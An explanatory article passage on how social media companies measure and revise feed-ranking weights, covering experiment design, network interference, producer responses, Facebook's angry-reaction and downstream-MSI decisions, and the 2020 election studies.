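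Instagram has since looked for notifications it can drop without such a loss. Meta (2022) describes an experiment that randomly dropped half of the notifications Instagram was about to send. This let engineers estimate how much a daily digest changes each user's behaviour, rather than how often the user taps on it. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that demotes repetitive notifications. It significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the share that people tapped. The higher share is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because removing the least interesting notifications raises it even if total taps fall. For example, if cutting ten notifications to six reduces the average number of taps from 1 to 0.8, the share tapped still rises from 10% to 13%.

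Within three months, YouTube also recovered from the early losses caused by demoting tabloid-style videos. But companies can't assume that early losses will reverse. When Facebook ended its first experiment with a chronological feed, time spent was still falling. To decide which early losses to tolerate, a company needs either a long test or a good reason to expect a recovery, such as better survey answers.

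Few teams have an incentive to wait for long-term results because, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute explains, companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage and investors look at quarterly growth. The institute's specialists recommend running holdouts continuously for at least 12 months.

### The "bad for the world" experiment

Companies often enforce a revenue floor by limiting lost visits, which are easier to measure than lost revenue. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how such a limit affected a model that predicted which posts users would call "bad for the world". Facebook's staff had surveyed users and found that they were more likely to describe the posts with the widest reach this way. In early tests, demoting the posts the model flagged made objectionable content less visible, but staff described the results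 in an internal summary as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version. Staff had looked for a version that lost no visits, in effect setting the floor at zero change. The summary doesn't mention any attempt to weigh the first version's reduction in objectionable posts against the visits it lost. Roose and colleagues give no figures for either effect, so the size of the trade-off that Facebook rejected is unknown. The tests were also early, and the lost visits might have come back.

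Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its impact on time spent. The internal summary doesn't contradict this, because it concerns sessions and describes a change that also had other effects.

Facebook briefly accepted a larger risk. Days after the November 2020 US election, Zuckerberg agreed to increase the weight on a score for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", though nobody knew how it would affect time spent. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

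### What it costs to show fewer hostile posts

Demoting hostile posts will probably reduce engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites a study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about their political opponents roughly twice as often as posts about their own side. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like the posts. He called this pattern natural, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that platforms helped to create it by rewarding people who post such things.

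The measured losses in engagement are smaller than this might suggest. *Better Feeds* reviews field experiments in which researchers used browser extensions to reorder posts on real platforms, including one that changed how much partisan hostility people saw. It concludes that ranking by values other than engagement is possible with "low to moderate trade-offs" in engagement. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent slightly more time on X on average across the alternative rankings.

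Engagement and abuse don't always rise together. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw far fewer posts than users with the usual ranking, yet the share of those posts that were borderline abusive was about 8% higher. The usual ranking did better on both measures, probably because it was based on more than engagement.

These experiments measured engagement rather than revenue. To estimate the effect on revenue, a company would still need to know how many ads users would have seen in the lost minutes, and whether advertisers would pay more to appear in a calmer feed.

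### Evidence from a lawsuit

A company can also protect its engagement by offering a healthier option but leaving it off by default. A 2023 lawsuit by Massachusetts against Meta quoted a 2021 internal document about controls for hiding like counts. When the feature was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* also cites an internal Instagram study in which hiding likes led to 2% fewer reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but had no effect on general wellbeing.

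A control that users must switch on can hardly affect average engagement or revenue when so few people use it, so it will pass almost any guardrail. It will also do very little for the average user. According to other internal documents from 2022 quoted in the case, young people rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings. The figures show how much the default matters, but not why Meta would prefer one default to the other. The 2% gain is small, and some people like to see the counts.

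## Effects on people the experiment does not measure

An A/B test records outcomes for the users in its arms, but a change in ranking weights affects other people too. Suppose a platform gives more weight to predicted comments:

| Who | How the change could affect them |
|---|---|
| Friends of test users | They get more comments on their posts and have more to reply to |
| Creators | Posts that start arguments bring them a larger audience |
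| Publishers | A provocative headline brings more readers than a careful one |
| Political parties | An attack on an opponent spreads further than a policy proposal |
| People discussed in posts | More strangers see a quarrel about them and join in |
| Citizens who don't use the platform | The parties they can vote for change their tone or their policies |

People without accounts are in neither arm, so the experiment does not measure any effect on them. The reactions of friends and producers (anyone who posts for an audience, including creators, publishers and political parties) can also make the comparison between the arms misleading.

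### Interference between friends

A randomised test assumes that a person's outcome doesn't depend on which arm other people are in. Statisticians call this kind of dependence interference.

Suppose new weights lead a user to write 1% more comments, and another 2% more if all her friends also have the new weights, because her friends' extra comments give her more to answer. If only some of her friends have the new weights, the additional increase is 2% multiplied by the share of her friends who have them.

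| Users with the new weights | Extra comments by users with them | Extra comments by users without them | Difference the test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Everyone | 3% | – | – |

The test measures a 1% increase, but the launch produces a 3% increase. Running the test on half of all users narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the estimate, because friends' comments then raise the outcome in both arms by the same amount. If the extra comments are insults, the test underestimates the harm in the same way.

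Interference can even make a helpful change look harmful. If the direct effect in this example were −1% instead of +1%, the test would show a loss, but launching the change would produce a 1% gain. In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) warn of this risk with changes that make a feed less immediately engaging but lead people to share more.

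### Why producers hardly react to a small test

Suppose a publisher's angriest posts usually reach 100,000 people each, and new weights would raise that by half. In a test on 1% of users, each post reaches 500 more people, or 0.5%, which the publisher won't notice. After launch, each post reaches 50,000 more, and the publisher has a good reason to write more angry posts. The theory of producers who game the weights therefore applies only after launch, when producers can see which posts gain reach under the new weights.

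A long-running holdout doesn't measure how a ranking change affects what producers write, because people in the holdout see posts from the same producers as everyone else. If a launch leads publishers to write angrier posts, people in the holdout see angrier posts too. Comparing the two groups shows only how the two rankings choose from the posts that producers now write.

This limits what Facebook could learn from its MSI holdout, in which slightly more people with the new ranking than with the old one reported the highest level of satisfaction. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and that many users felt their feeds had got worse. Both results could be right if posts had got worse for everyone, including people with the old ranking. The surveys alone can't establish this, since people may complain about their feeds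 in any year.

### Randomising groups of friends

One remedy for interference is to assign each cluster of friends to a single arm. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues at Cornell and Facebook worked out the theory in *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013). To estimate the effect of a full launch, a platform needs users who have the new weights and whose friends all have them too. If a coin toss assigns each person separately, a user with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being in that position. If she and her friends belong to three clusters, and a coin toss assigns each cluster, the chance is 1 in 8.

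Meta has adopted this approach, using algorithms that detect communities in its network of friendships, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). But it works poorly when friendships don't form separate groups. When LinkedIn divided its members into 10,000 clusters of similar size, the average member had 80% of their connections in other clusters. *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023) reports that LinkedIn had little success with such tests.

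LinkedIn therefore developed a design that measures only one person in each cluster, called the ego. It gives all of an ego's connections the same version of the feed, then compares egos whose connections have the new version with egos whose connections have the old one. If every ego keeps the old version, the difference measures only the effect of changing the connections' feeds. If each ego gets the same version as their connections, it measures the total effect of changing everyone's feed.

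A member can belong to only one cluster, so most egos lose some of their connections to other clusters. The table applies each design to the earlier example, with half of all users on the new weights.

| Design | Gap between arms in the share of friends with the new weights | Estimated effect (true effect 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | 0 points | 1.0% |
| Clusters with 80% of friends outside | 20 points | 1.4% |
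| Egos who lose 20% of their connections | 80 points | 2.6% |

In an ordinary A/B test at LinkedIn, a new ranking lowered engagement by 5% but raised likes, comments and reshares by 16%. The company then compared 80,000 members who all kept the old ranking. Those whose connections had the new ranking were 3.1% more engaged than the others. If the two effects add up, launching the new ranking to everyone would have lowered engagement by about 2% rather than 5%.

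Another LinkedIn experiment tested a feed ranking that shifted attention from people who already received many likes and comments to people who received few. People whose connections' feeds used this ranking posted 0.3% more and gave 1% more likes. The evidence is weak, because differences at least this large would appear about 9% of the time even if the ranking had no effect.

Ego designs need many users. LinkedIn has to assign about 10 million members to measure 200,000 egos. *Ego Group Partition* (2024) names the resulting lack of statistical power as a limitation. LinkedIn could reliably detect only changes in sessions of at least 1.5%, or 1% with a better way of assigning the egos. Meta's ranking by predicted likelihood of returning raised sessions by 0.03%, so an ego test would have missed it. A later version of LinkedIn's method uses five times as many egos, which would reduce the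 smallest detectable effect by a little over half.

Using the clusters also removes the best-connected members from other tests. The members left over were 14% less engaged than the average member and posted 29% less. Because people's connections change, Saint-Jacques and colleagues advise against using clusters more than a month old, so the design is unsuitable for outcomes that change slowly, such as wellbeing.

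### Randomising producers

A platform can find out how producers respond by randomising them instead of the people who see their posts. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe such an experiment at Facebook in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*.

They explain the aim with an example in which two viewers each see one post today and one tomorrow. In invented numbers, producer A's post today is worth 0.8 to each viewer and producer B's is worth 0.5. A won't post tomorrow whatever happens, but B will post something also worth 0.5 to each viewer if at least one of them engages today. Tomorrow's value counts 90% as much as today's. If both viewers see A's post, the total is 1.6. If one of them sees B's post instead and engages with it, the total is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2.2. Even the viewer who sees the worse post today is better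 off over the two days, with 0.95 instead of 0.8.

To find producers like B, Facebook picked 2% of producers at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. Compared with another random 2%, they received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, and posted 0.19% more. The average response was therefore tiny, but it varied between producers. The team estimated how much each one would respond in three steps:

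1. One model predicts how much a producer will post with the extra reach, from traits such as audience size and past activity.
2. Another makes the same prediction without it.
3. A third learns to predict the difference between the two, which becomes the producer's score.

When the team split producers by the trait that mattered most, extra reach raised posting by 1.5% (±1.1) in one group and by 0.11% (±0.17) in the other.

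Facebook then used the scores in its ranking, giving more reach to producers who were likely to respond by posting more. It gave a small holdout group of producers the average score so that it could keep retraining the model, and found that weekly retraining worked reasonably well. It also tried using the scores in a goal metric that gives more weight to engagement with producers who respond to it.

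The gains from such an experiment don't carry over directly to a launch, because the extra reach for 2% of producers comes from everyone else's share of the feed, and a platform can't give every producer more reach at once. The published results measure how much producers posted, not whether viewers were glad to see the extra posts.

The experiment also gave a producer's posts more reach whatever they contained, so it couldn't show whether weights that favour arguments lead to angrier posts. To test that, a platform could use the new weights to score randomly chosen producers' posts for all of their followers, then compare the tone of their posts with that of other producers' posts after several months. But posts scored under two sets of weights would then compete in the same feed. Because a heavier comment weight raises the score of every post it applies to, engineers would have to rescale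 the scores. Otherwise, the chosen producers would gain reach whatever they posted.

### Randomising whole countries

Changing the weights for a whole country is the only design that covers everyone in the first table. Nearly all of a user's friends have the new feed, local publishers and political parties have a reason to adapt, and researchers can also survey people who don't use the platform.

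The drawback is that each country counts as one unit, however many people live there. Suppose commenting in a typical country drifts by about 3% over a few months for unrelated reasons, such as an election or a heatwave. With five countries in each arm, the standard error is √(3²/5 + 3²/5) = 1.9%, so even the 3% effect from the earlier example would usually not be statistically significant. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 16 countries per arm. Most weight changes have smaller effects, and detecting those would take more countries than exist.

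The countries also have to be chosen at random. By April 2020 Facebook was reducing the credit posts got for predicted comments and reshares further down a chain of sharing in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Both had seen serious ethnic violence, so comparing them with calmer countries would reveal little about the effect of the ranking change.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

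Facebook introduced MSI without an experiment that could measure how producers would respond. Most of the evidence on how they responded comes from what they later told the company, which Hagey and Horwitz found in internal documents.

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

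Political parties made similar complaints. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar accounts from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

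Publishers' traffic also fell. The table compares the first half of 2018 with the six months before, using figures from the data firm Comscore.

| Site | Change in traffic |
|---|---|
| ABC News | −12% |
| BuzzFeed | −13% |
| Breitbart | −46% |
| Topix, a site for local community forums | −53% |

Facebook had warned publishers that they would lose reach, so some fall is unsurprising. Topix's former chief executive said Facebook had been the site's main source of traffic. But the figures don't separate the effect of MSI from other causes. The four sites are not a random sample, and in January 2018 Mosseri also announced a change that favoured news sources users trusted, which could have hurt some sites more than others.

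The complaints about tone matter more because no A/B test on users could have detected such a change. They came from several countries, and the Polish party was admitting something unflattering about itself. Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously, writing that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". An outside report in 2019, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), also found that articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns became more prominent after the ranking change.

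There are also reasons to be cautious about this evidence. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and wanted the change reversed, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame the algorithm. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, from a report written a month before European Parliament elections, when parties would probably have attacked each other more anyway. In Spain, insults and threats on public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began before MSI, with the Catalan independence crisis of autumn 2017. Producers can also be wrong about what caused a change in their reach. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, blamed a decline in political videos on the push for a healthier feed, but he had first noticed the decline in mid-2017, months before the MSI announcement.

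The testimony is good evidence that producers believed attacks did well on Facebook and that some wrote more of them as a result. It can't show how much of the rise in negative posts MSI caused. Comparing what the same parties posted on Facebook and elsewhere, before and after January 2018, would have provided stronger evidence.

Facebook conceded part of the complaint. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that Facebook had an integrity team to limit the damage. Spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", since partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but the parties had claimed only that the change had made their own posts more negative.

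### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta ran several large experiments on feeds and political attitudes around the 2020 US presidential election. Three changed what people saw on Facebook from 24 September to 23 December. The main political outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2020 chronological feed test mentioned earlier, which covered Instagram as well as Facebook. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), the same team removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the third experiment, which showed 23,377 people about a third less content from friends, groups and Pages that shared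 their politics.

| Change to the Facebook feed | Effect on what people saw and did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Less time on the platform, more political and untrustworthy content, just over half as much uncivil content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, fewer clicks and reactions, less knowledge of the news among participants | None detected |
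| Fewer like-minded sources | Less uncivil language, more posts from the other side | None detected |

These results are fairly precise, since each experiment could detect an average effect of about 0.03 standard deviations. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge later reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the 2020 experiments could easily have missed an effect of that size.

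The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* quotes Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the two academics who led the project, on why attitudes didn't change. They suggested the reason might be that a few months was too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people also get political information elsewhere.

Interference is another possible reason. About 194,000 people agreed to take part in the Facebook studies, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). That is fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 208 million adult American users whose politics Meta could estimate. Almost all of a participant's friends therefore kept the usual feed, which influenced what they posted and shared. Publishers and parties also had no reason to change their posts. Milli and colleagues point out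 that the chronological experiment does not measure any effect a ranking has by changing what people produce.

These experiments therefore show what happens when one person gets a different feed while everyone else's stays the same. They give a company little reason to expect large political effects from changing a few users' feeds. They don't show what would have happened if Facebook had removed reshares for the whole country, or if it had never introduced MSI.

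#### A control group that changed

Another problem with the chronological experiment is that the control group's feed changed during the study, which the published paper didn't mention. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud.

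Guess and colleagues reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views on Facebook going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November. If the emergency changes to the ranking caused the whole fall and lasted until the experiment ended, the usual feed without them would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than 40.9% less.

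This estimate is rough. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of misinformation around the election could have made the later fall look larger. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might have differed under a different usual ranking. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta paid for the study and supplied 12 of its authors, though it had no right to approve the results before publication.

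The emergency changes could also have affected the result on attitudes. If they made the usual feed less inflammatory, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a milder version of Facebook than people normally saw.

#### Turning a ranking off doesn't undo it

A later experiment on X suggests another reason for the 2020 results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

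X's ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they switched to a chronological feed. If Facebook's ranking had influenced whom people followed in a similar way, three months without it would not have reversed the effect. But the finding comes from only about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may react differently from other users. It also concerns X under a particular owner, and Facebook's ranking may have favoured different accounts.

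### Moving hostile posts on X

None of the 2020 experiments targeted political hostility directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did, run on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

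The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. After three days with the normal feed, one treatment group had hostile posts moved far down the feed for a week, and the other had extra ones inserted. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
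| Change in hostile content seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while scrolling, 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling, 0 to 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

A shift of about two degrees is roughly what three years of rising hostility between American parties would produce. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, so chance is a less likely explanation. Participants' reported emotions showed no significant change after the experiment, so the effects on anger and sadness didn't last.

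In an earlier version of *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), people shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw instead of 0.74%, and liked 4.15% instead of 4.96%. The researchers concluded that any effect on engagement would probably be small, because none of the differences was statistically significant. But the estimated falls of 38% and 16% aren't small, and the experiment was too small to tell whether they were real. A company with a 1% limit on lost revenue would need a much larger test.

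The Prosocial Ranking Challenge provides a partial check, since it was larger and longer. Across its five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other side but cooler towards their own. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, while time on X rose. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that ranking can slightly reduce hostility between parties, at least among Americans who use these sites on a computer during an election.

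Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate the effect of changing a platform's ranking for everyone. They expect that effect to be larger, because less polarized people share less polarizing content and producers would have a reason to be more constructive. If X demoted hostile posts for all its users, a party that lost reach by attacking its opponents might attack them less, but it might also learn to phrase its attacks so that the language model missed them. Neither response could happen while only a few hundred people had the new ranking.

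## Revising weights after launch

Publishers and political parties adapt to new weights only after launch, so some of the evidence about a weight is unavailable until it applies to everyone. A company therefore has to keep reviewing its weights, and it helps to decide in advance what evidence would justify changing one. Facebook's internal documents cover two such reviews in detail, one of the "angry" reaction and one of a model that predicted how much interaction a post would attract as people reshared it.

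### What to watch, and for how long

A platform should check regularly whether each action it rewards still indicates value. It can take posts that fact-checkers or survey respondents have rated and compare how often people take the action on good and bad ones. Suppose people press "angry" on 3% of views of false posts and 0.5% of views of other posts (invented figures). With a weight of 5, the reaction gives false posts an average scoring advantage of 5 × (0.03 − 0.005) = 0.125, equal to a 12.5-percentage-point higher chance of a like if likes have a weight of 1. If people value the false posts less, the reaction's value-faithfulness is negative, and so is the best weight for users. A gap like this is enough reason to reconsider the weight, even if engagement has held up.

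Complaints from producers are another reason to revisit the weights, because they can arrive before the statistics do. In November 2018, ten months after the MSI launch, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments. According to Metz, the researcher checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and saw the same pattern beyond BuzzFeed. This showed that publishers could profit from hostility, which was enough to justify a closer look at the weights. It didn't show that the ranking was to blame, since controversial stories may simply attract both clicks and insults.

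How long to keep a holdout depends on the slowest effect the company wants to detect. If an effect follows the curve that Google found for ads, L × (1 − e^(−t/τ)), it reaches 95% of its full size after three times τ. That means keeping the holdout for six months if τ is 60 days and a year if it is 120. Facebook's quality signals seemed to reduce activity after a month but increased it over two years, so a year is a sensible minimum.

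To find out which weight is causing a problem, a platform can give a small random group of users the current feed with one weight set to zero. A holdout from a whole year of changes can't separate the effect of one weight from the rest. A test that removes a protection can harm the users in it, so it is riskier than one that removes a reward suspected of causing the problem. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook once turned off safety measures for some users, who then saw more misinformation and more "sexual/shocking" content.

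### The angry reaction, from five likes to none

Before Facebook launched MSI, an employee playing "devil's advocate" asked whether weighting reactions, including the angry reaction, five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to a screenshot described by Nieman Lab. A colleague replied that it was possible. Facebook then took nearly three years to reduce the angry reaction's weight to zero.

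| Date | Angry | Other emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| January 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 for "love"; accounts of the others range from 1 to 2 |

CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* is the source for the January date. It gives the earlier value as 5, so it seems to omit the 2018 cut. Some of the documents concern ranking weights and others concern metric points, and Facebook appears to have changed both.

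In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. It still gave each angry reaction four times the weight of a like, so the same reactions could both raise and lower a post's ranking. Merrill and Oremus couldn't tell from the documents how widely Facebook used the demotion.

By November 2019 researchers had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine posts. Staff had already proposed cutting several reactions to the value of a like or less. A later version of the proposal would have kept "love" and "sad" at the value of four likes because they were safer. Facebook cancelled a worldwide launch at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that the "voice of caution" had won by not distinguishing between emotions.

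Staff on the cautious side argued that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on posts that provoke it. Someone who presses "angry" on a true report of police corruption may be very glad to have seen it. But giving every reaction the same weight is also a judgement about emotions, and by then Facebook had evidence against equal weights. Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers.

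Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that press coverage made it seem as if Facebook had singled out anger for a boost, when "love" had the same weight. The correction is fair, and it makes the case more useful to other companies, because any team that gives a whole group of actions the same weight can reward hostility without intending to.

The last choice was between weights of 0 and 0.5. Staff asked the communications department which value was "more externally defendable", then proposed zero, according to a July 2020 document quoted by Metz. Public relations could affect other ranking decisions too. According to an internal Facebook note on political influence, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the algorithms.

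### Why the change cost so little

After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all.

The small number of "angry" clicks helps explain this. In 2020 people pressed "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At 5 points per reaction, "angry" would have contributed about 2.1 billion points a week, less than 2% of the total for the three buttons. At 1.5 points, its share was below 1%. Removing so few points could hardly affect average activity, but it could greatly affect the posts that received most of the "angry" reactions.

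Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a political rumour, a 10% chance of pressing "angry" on it, and a 30% chance of liking a friend's photo. If a like has a weight of 1 and "angry" a weight of 5, the rumour scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 and the photo 0.30. The photo ranks higher once the weight on "angry" falls below 2.5, as it did at Facebook in January 2020.

The finding of no trade-off therefore covers only the last step, from 1.5 to zero. Facebook also changed other weights at about the same time. For example, it raised the weight on "love" and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. The reported results don't give the size of the improvement, separate the effects of these changes, or show whether posts about real injustices lost reach.

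"Haha" and "wow" kept positive weights, although researchers had linked them to the same kinds of posts as angry reactions. A "haha" on a joke probably indicates value, so a weight that varied by topic might have worked better than a single weight for all posts. Meta has since begun ranking a post lower when its system predicts an angry reaction.

Other weights also stayed in place until they caused trouble. Facebook encouraged live video by letting its weight go as high as 600, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. It capped the weight at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook often demoted a bad post by halving its score, but a score of a billion would have to be halved about 22 times to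 fall to 300.

### How downstream MSI worked

Facebook began using downstream MSI around 2019, according to *Key takeaways from Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's Senate testimony* (Ordonez, 2021). Downstream MSI predicted how likely other people were to comment on a post or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares, whereas an ordinary prediction concerns the actions of the person whose feed is being ranked. A high downstream prediction moved the post up in that person's feed.

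A simplified formula shows why such a model favours posts that spread through long chains. Suppose each reshare earns m points from the people who see it and leads to r further reshares on average, where r is less than 1. Those lead to r² more, and so on, so one reshare by the first user eventually earns

m × (1 + r + r² + …) = m/(1 − r)

If the first user reshares the post with probability s, the downstream term in its score is s × m/(1 − r). With s = 1% and m = 20, this term is 0.22 for a holiday photo with r = 0.1 and 2.0 for a rumour with r = 0.9, nine times as much, even though this user is equally likely to reshare either.

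Long reshare chains also carried a lot of misinformation. In a study described by Social Media Today, 38% of views of link posts with misinformation came after two reshares, as did 65% of views of photos with misinformation. The figure for Facebook Page content in general was about 20%. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. He argued that harmful posts often went viral before Facebook could detect them.

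Staff then tested a weaker downstream term on civic and health posts. Hagey and Horwitz report that early tests showed this helped reduce the spread of false content, and that Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020. They don't give the size of the reduction.

The change depended on software to recognise civic and health posts. Haugen told the US Senate that the software missed 80 to 90% of this sensitive content, which kept the old ranking, according to the transcript published by Rev (2021). She added that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six languages.

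### Testing the change on everything

Removing the downstream term from all posts would avoid the need to recognise any topic. An undated internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a one-month test of this in most of the countries that Facebook considered at greatest risk of violence, excluding the United States. Three arms with 1% of users each would try different remedies, and another 1% would serve as the control group:

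- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- demoting posts at least two reshares away from the original
- removing downstream MSI from the ranking of all content.

Staff thought these remedies would be easier to defend than demoting particular posts, because they did not require judging a post's content. Demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

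A test of this size would probably underestimate the benefit of a full launch, because a chain of reshares passes through many people's feeds. Suppose a change makes each person 20% less likely to see a given reshare. In a small test, people with the new ranking see 20% fewer reshares of the rumour, since almost everyone earlier in the chain still has the old one. If everyone gets the change, r falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the expected length of the chain falls from 10 reshares to 3.6, a drop of 64%. The test would underestimate the loss of MSI for the same reason.

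### The April 2020 exchange

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented several proposals to Zuckerberg. One was to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health posts, and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

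Haugen gave the Senate a harsher account, testifying that Zuckerberg had declined to remove downstream MSI, even just in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had "any impact" on overall MSI. Stepanov's note is closer to the event, and the condition in it is looser, a "material" loss rather than any loss. Facebook responded to the testimony by pointing out that Haugen had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives.

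Zuckerberg did approve several proposals at what appears to have been the same meeting, described by Time, including one to demote posts according to each user's own feedback. Staff gave lower priority to a plan against pages that built an audience by recycling posts that had already gone viral, writing that after Zuckerberg's feedback they would focus on projects with a "clearer integrity impact". These pages accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views. The presentation predicted that the plan would cause no loss of visits or likes, though some researchers noted elsewhere that acting against the tactic might reduce MSI. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that researchers had remained free to pursue the idea and that initial results hadn't shown a significant effect.

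Haugen suggested that Facebook kept downstream MSI because employees' bonuses depended on the metric. She stressed that this was only a theory she and Horwitz had come up with. Earlier that year, Facebook had told the Senate that it didn't judge product staff by any single metric.

### Letting a metric judge its own replacement

Facebook measured the harm from downstream MSI by counting misinformation and inflammatory posts, but whether it would launch a remedy depended on the effect on MSI. The downstream model was built to find posts that would generate more MSI, so removing it would lower MSI if the model worked at all.

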